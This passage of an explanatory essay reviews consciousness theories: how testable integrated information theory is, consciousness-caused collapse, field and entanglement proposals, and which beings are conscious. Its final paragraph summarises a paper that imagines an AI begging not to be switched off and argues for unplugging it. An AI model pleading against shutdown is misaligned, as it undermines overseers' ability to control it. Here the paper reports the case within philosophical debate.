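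The computer scientist Scott Aaronson also found that a large enough grid of simple, inactive logic gates can have a higher Φ than a human brain. Barrett and colleagues reply that Φ shouldn't be the only measure of how rich a mind is. According to the theory, the grid would experience only an empty space in which nothing ever happened. This makes the result less absurd, though many people will still doubt that the grid experiences anything.

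### Is the theory testable?

In September 2023, more than 100 researchers signed an open letter that called integrated information theory pseudoscience. They objected partly to its panpsychism and partly to claims that experiments had supported it. Panpsychism is a poor reason for the label, since a theory can have surprising implications and still be scientific, but the complaint about evidence is stronger.

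Barrett and colleagues, who are fairly sympathetic to integrated information theory, say that nobody has calculated Φ for any real physical system. The formula requires that a system's next state depend only on its present state. At the scales neuroscientists usually model, what a brain does next also depends on its earlier states, so the formula gives no answer for brains.

Researchers have instead used stand-ins for Φ. The most successful is the magnetic-pulse test from anaesthesia research. Its results fit the theory, but Barrett and colleagues compare using it this way to judging a country's standard of living by its economic output. The two may rise together, but no formula connects them. Such stand-ins also reflect at most two of the theory's six features, and workspace theorists can explain the test's results too.

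Calling the theory pseudoscience still seems too harsh. Its supporters made risky predictions about the brain and let others test them, and one of the most important predictions failed. But the boldest claim, that every experience is identical to a structure the formula describes, can't be tested until someone repairs the formula. Even then, physicalists and property dualists could both accept a successful result.

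### Does consciousness collapse quantum states?

Some dualists make a claim physicists could test. In quantum mechanics, a particle can be in a superposition, a combination of states such as being here and being there. When someone measures its position, they always find it in one place. According to textbooks, the measurement makes the superposition collapse, but physicists disagree about what counts as a measurement. In 1961 the physicist Eugene Wigner suggested that the collapse happens when a conscious being becomes involved.

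Chalmers and McQueen (2021), in *Consciousness and the Collapse of the Wave Function*, develop the idea that consciousness causes collapse, without endorsing it. They point out that many physicists reject the idea because it seems to require dualism, while many philosophers reject dualism because physics seems to leave no role for consciousness. Causing collapse would give consciousness a role, so neither objection works against someone who accepts both dualism and the collapse idea.

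In the simplest version, consciousness can never be in a superposition. If a particle's position is about to put someone into a superposition of seeing a red light and seeing a blue one, their experience immediately becomes one or the other, and everything connected with it takes on a definite state too. This version fails because of what Chalmers and McQueen call the Zeno problem.

Quantum systems change from one definite state to another by passing through superpositions. Suppose a system left alone for one second has a 1% chance of having changed when someone measures it. Over short periods this chance grows with the square of the time, so after a tenth of a second it is only 0.01%. If someone measures the system ten times in that second, and each measurement usually returns it to its original state, the total chance of a change is about 0.1%. With a hundred measurements it is about 0.01%,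 and with continuous measurement it is zero. A consciousness that could never be in a superposition would behave as if something were measuring it continuously, so it could never change. Nobody could wake up from a nap, and consciousness could never have begun.

In the revised version, superpositions of consciousness are possible but unstable. Chalmers and McQueen compare the process to a game between two gamblers who start with $60 and $40 and bet a dollar on each coin toss. Eventually one of them has all the money, and 60% of the time it is the one who started with $60. Similarly, the weights of two experiences in a superposition rise and fall at random until only one experience remains, with the same probabilities as in ordinary quantum mechanics. The more the two experiences differ, the faster this happens. Chalmers and McQueen use integrated information theory to measure the difference,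 though another precise theory of consciousness might also work.

This solves the Zeno problem if collapse is slow enough to allow change and fast enough to give people definite experiences. But people might then be in small superpositions of experience most of the time, and nobody knows what that would be like. Chalmers and McQueen suggest that we might be unable to notice it.

### What would a collapse experiment show?

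Superpositions can produce interference, a pattern that disappears when they collapse. Physicists have seen interference in molecules of about 2,000 atoms. This result already refutes the view that consciousness is present in the simplest matter, varies with properties such as position, and collapses superpositions quickly. Panpsychists who accept consciousness-driven collapse therefore have to say that collapse is slow in simple things.

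The most direct test would be to isolate a person completely, put them into a superposition of two experiences and look for interference. Interference would be strong evidence that human consciousness doesn't cause collapse, at least not quickly. Nobody knows how to do this, so Chalmers and McQueen suggest starting with a quantum computer. If integrated information theory is right, even two connected switches have different experiences in different states, and engineers could put such a pair into a superposition.

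This test may be harder to interpret than it sounds. *Quantum Superpositions of Conscious States in a Minimal Integrated Information Model* (McQueen, Durham and Müller, 2023) describes a possible version in which two photons travel around a loop of optical cable. But the paper proves that a few simple collapse terms can't generally make the speed of collapse match how much the experiences differ. The number of terms needed grows very quickly. In the latest version of integrated information theory, the description of one five-part system includes more than 13,000 relations, and the equations would need a corresponding number of terms. A theory with that many terms is hard to test and hard to believe as a basic law.

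Suppose a test showed that conscious systems collapse superpositions and similar unconscious ones don't. Physicalists could say that a complex physical property causes the collapse and that consciousness is that property, while dualists could say that the experience causes it. If the property and the experience always occur together, no experiment could tell the two views apart, as Chalmers and McQueen acknowledge. They prefer the dualist reading on philosophical grounds, because it makes the basic law concern a basic property and gives experience a role in causing behaviour.

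A positive result would still matter, because physicalists would have to accept a new basic law about a complicated arrangement of matter, the kind of law Smart found unbelievable when dualists proposed it. They could no longer say that physics works the same way in brains as everywhere else. A negative result would be less informative, because most dualists don't believe that consciousness causes collapse.

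Kent, who thinks there may be new laws of physics connected with consciousness, wants a wider search. He suggests looking for unexpected outputs from quantum computers, experimenting on living organisms, and having people far apart observe measurements on entangled particles. He accepts that nobody has seen a dramatic anomaly in living things, so any effect must be subtle. He thinks there is a 15% chance that laws exist that would allow an effective "consciousness meter". Such a device would be very useful, but its readings would be as open to rival interpretations as the results of a collapse experiment.

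### Fields and entangled brains

Other recent proposals identify consciousness with a field or a quantum state. We can reasonably judge them by asking what observation would count against them.

Barrett and colleagues discuss basing integrated information theory on the brain's electromagnetic field, because fundamental physics describes continuous fields rather than separate units like neurons. To test whether the field itself matters, researchers would have to change it without changing which neurons fire. But then the person would move and speak exactly as before, so they couldn't report any difference. If the firing changed too, theories based on neurons would also predict a change in experience. The proposal might improve the mathematics, but it is hard to see how an experiment could show that the field matters rather than the firing.

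In 2025 the materials scientist Maria Strømme proposed that consciousness is a universal field from which space, time and matter arise, with individual minds as local excitations of it. If this field changes how particles behave in brains, the proposal faces Carroll's objection that experiments should already have detected any field strong enough to affect neurons. If the field changes nothing and known physics is how it appears, no observation counts against the proposal. It is then a form of idealism expressed in the language of physics, and the arguments for and against idealism apply to it.

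In *Quantum panprotopsychism and a consciousness-centered universe*, Gambini (2025) takes a greater risk of being proved wrong. Like others who hope that entanglement will solve the combination problem, he thinks entangled subjects merge into one. His version requires the brain to contain large, stable entangled states that influence when neurons fire. One candidate is a network of Posner molecules, small calcium phosphate clusters that the physicist Matthew Fisher has suggested might stay entangled in the brain.

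Researchers could look for such states, and if thorough searches found none, that would be strong evidence against Gambini's account of human minds. This makes it more testable than Strømme's view. But he also says that finding them would make some view like his "extremely plausible", which is too strong. Entanglement is part of ordinary physics, so a physicalist could say that the entangled state constitutes the experience. The discovery would show how a brain could be a single physical system in an unusually strong sense, but not that the system's parts have a primitive form of experience.

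### Which things are conscious?

*Consciousness science* calls a test for consciousness in infants, unresponsive patients and animals a key goal. Researchers can check such a test on adults by asking what they experience, but an octopus can't tell them, so there they must rely on a theory about which features of human brains matter. The views in this debate suggest different answers, and the table gives roughly what a typical supporter of each would say.

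| View | An octopus | An amoeba | A rock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity theory | Only if its brain has the same kinds of state as ours | No | No |
| Functionalism, or dualism with Chalmers's principle | Yes, if its states play the right roles | Probably not | No |
| Panpsychism about particles | Probably | Perhaps | Its particles are, but the rock probably isn't |
| Integrated information theory | Probably | Perhaps | Small parts of it are, but the rock probably isn't |
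| Analytic idealism | Yes | Yes | No |

A functionalist and a dualist can agree about exactly which animals are conscious, and two physicalists can disagree about whether octopuses are. Biologists can therefore learn a good deal about whether octopuses feel pain without first deciding what pain is.

Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, take this approach to machines. They set aside what consciousness is and sort theories by the level of organisation that each treats as decisive, from outward behaviour to an organism's interaction with its surroundings. Their illustrative probabilities that current language models can be conscious range from below 1% to about 80%, depending on the assumptions, and they warn that evidence doesn't establish this range. Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice*,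 think the metaphysics settles the question. They defend a version of idealism in which only living bodies that maintain themselves can be subjects, and conclude that an AI that begs not to be switched off is only a mimic. If there were only enough power for the AI or a premature baby's incubator, they would unplug the AI. They accept that evidence alone can't establish their metaphysics, but argue that it is simpler and more coherent than physicalism. An idealist could still reject their conclusion, because idealism alone doesn't imply that only living things are subjects.
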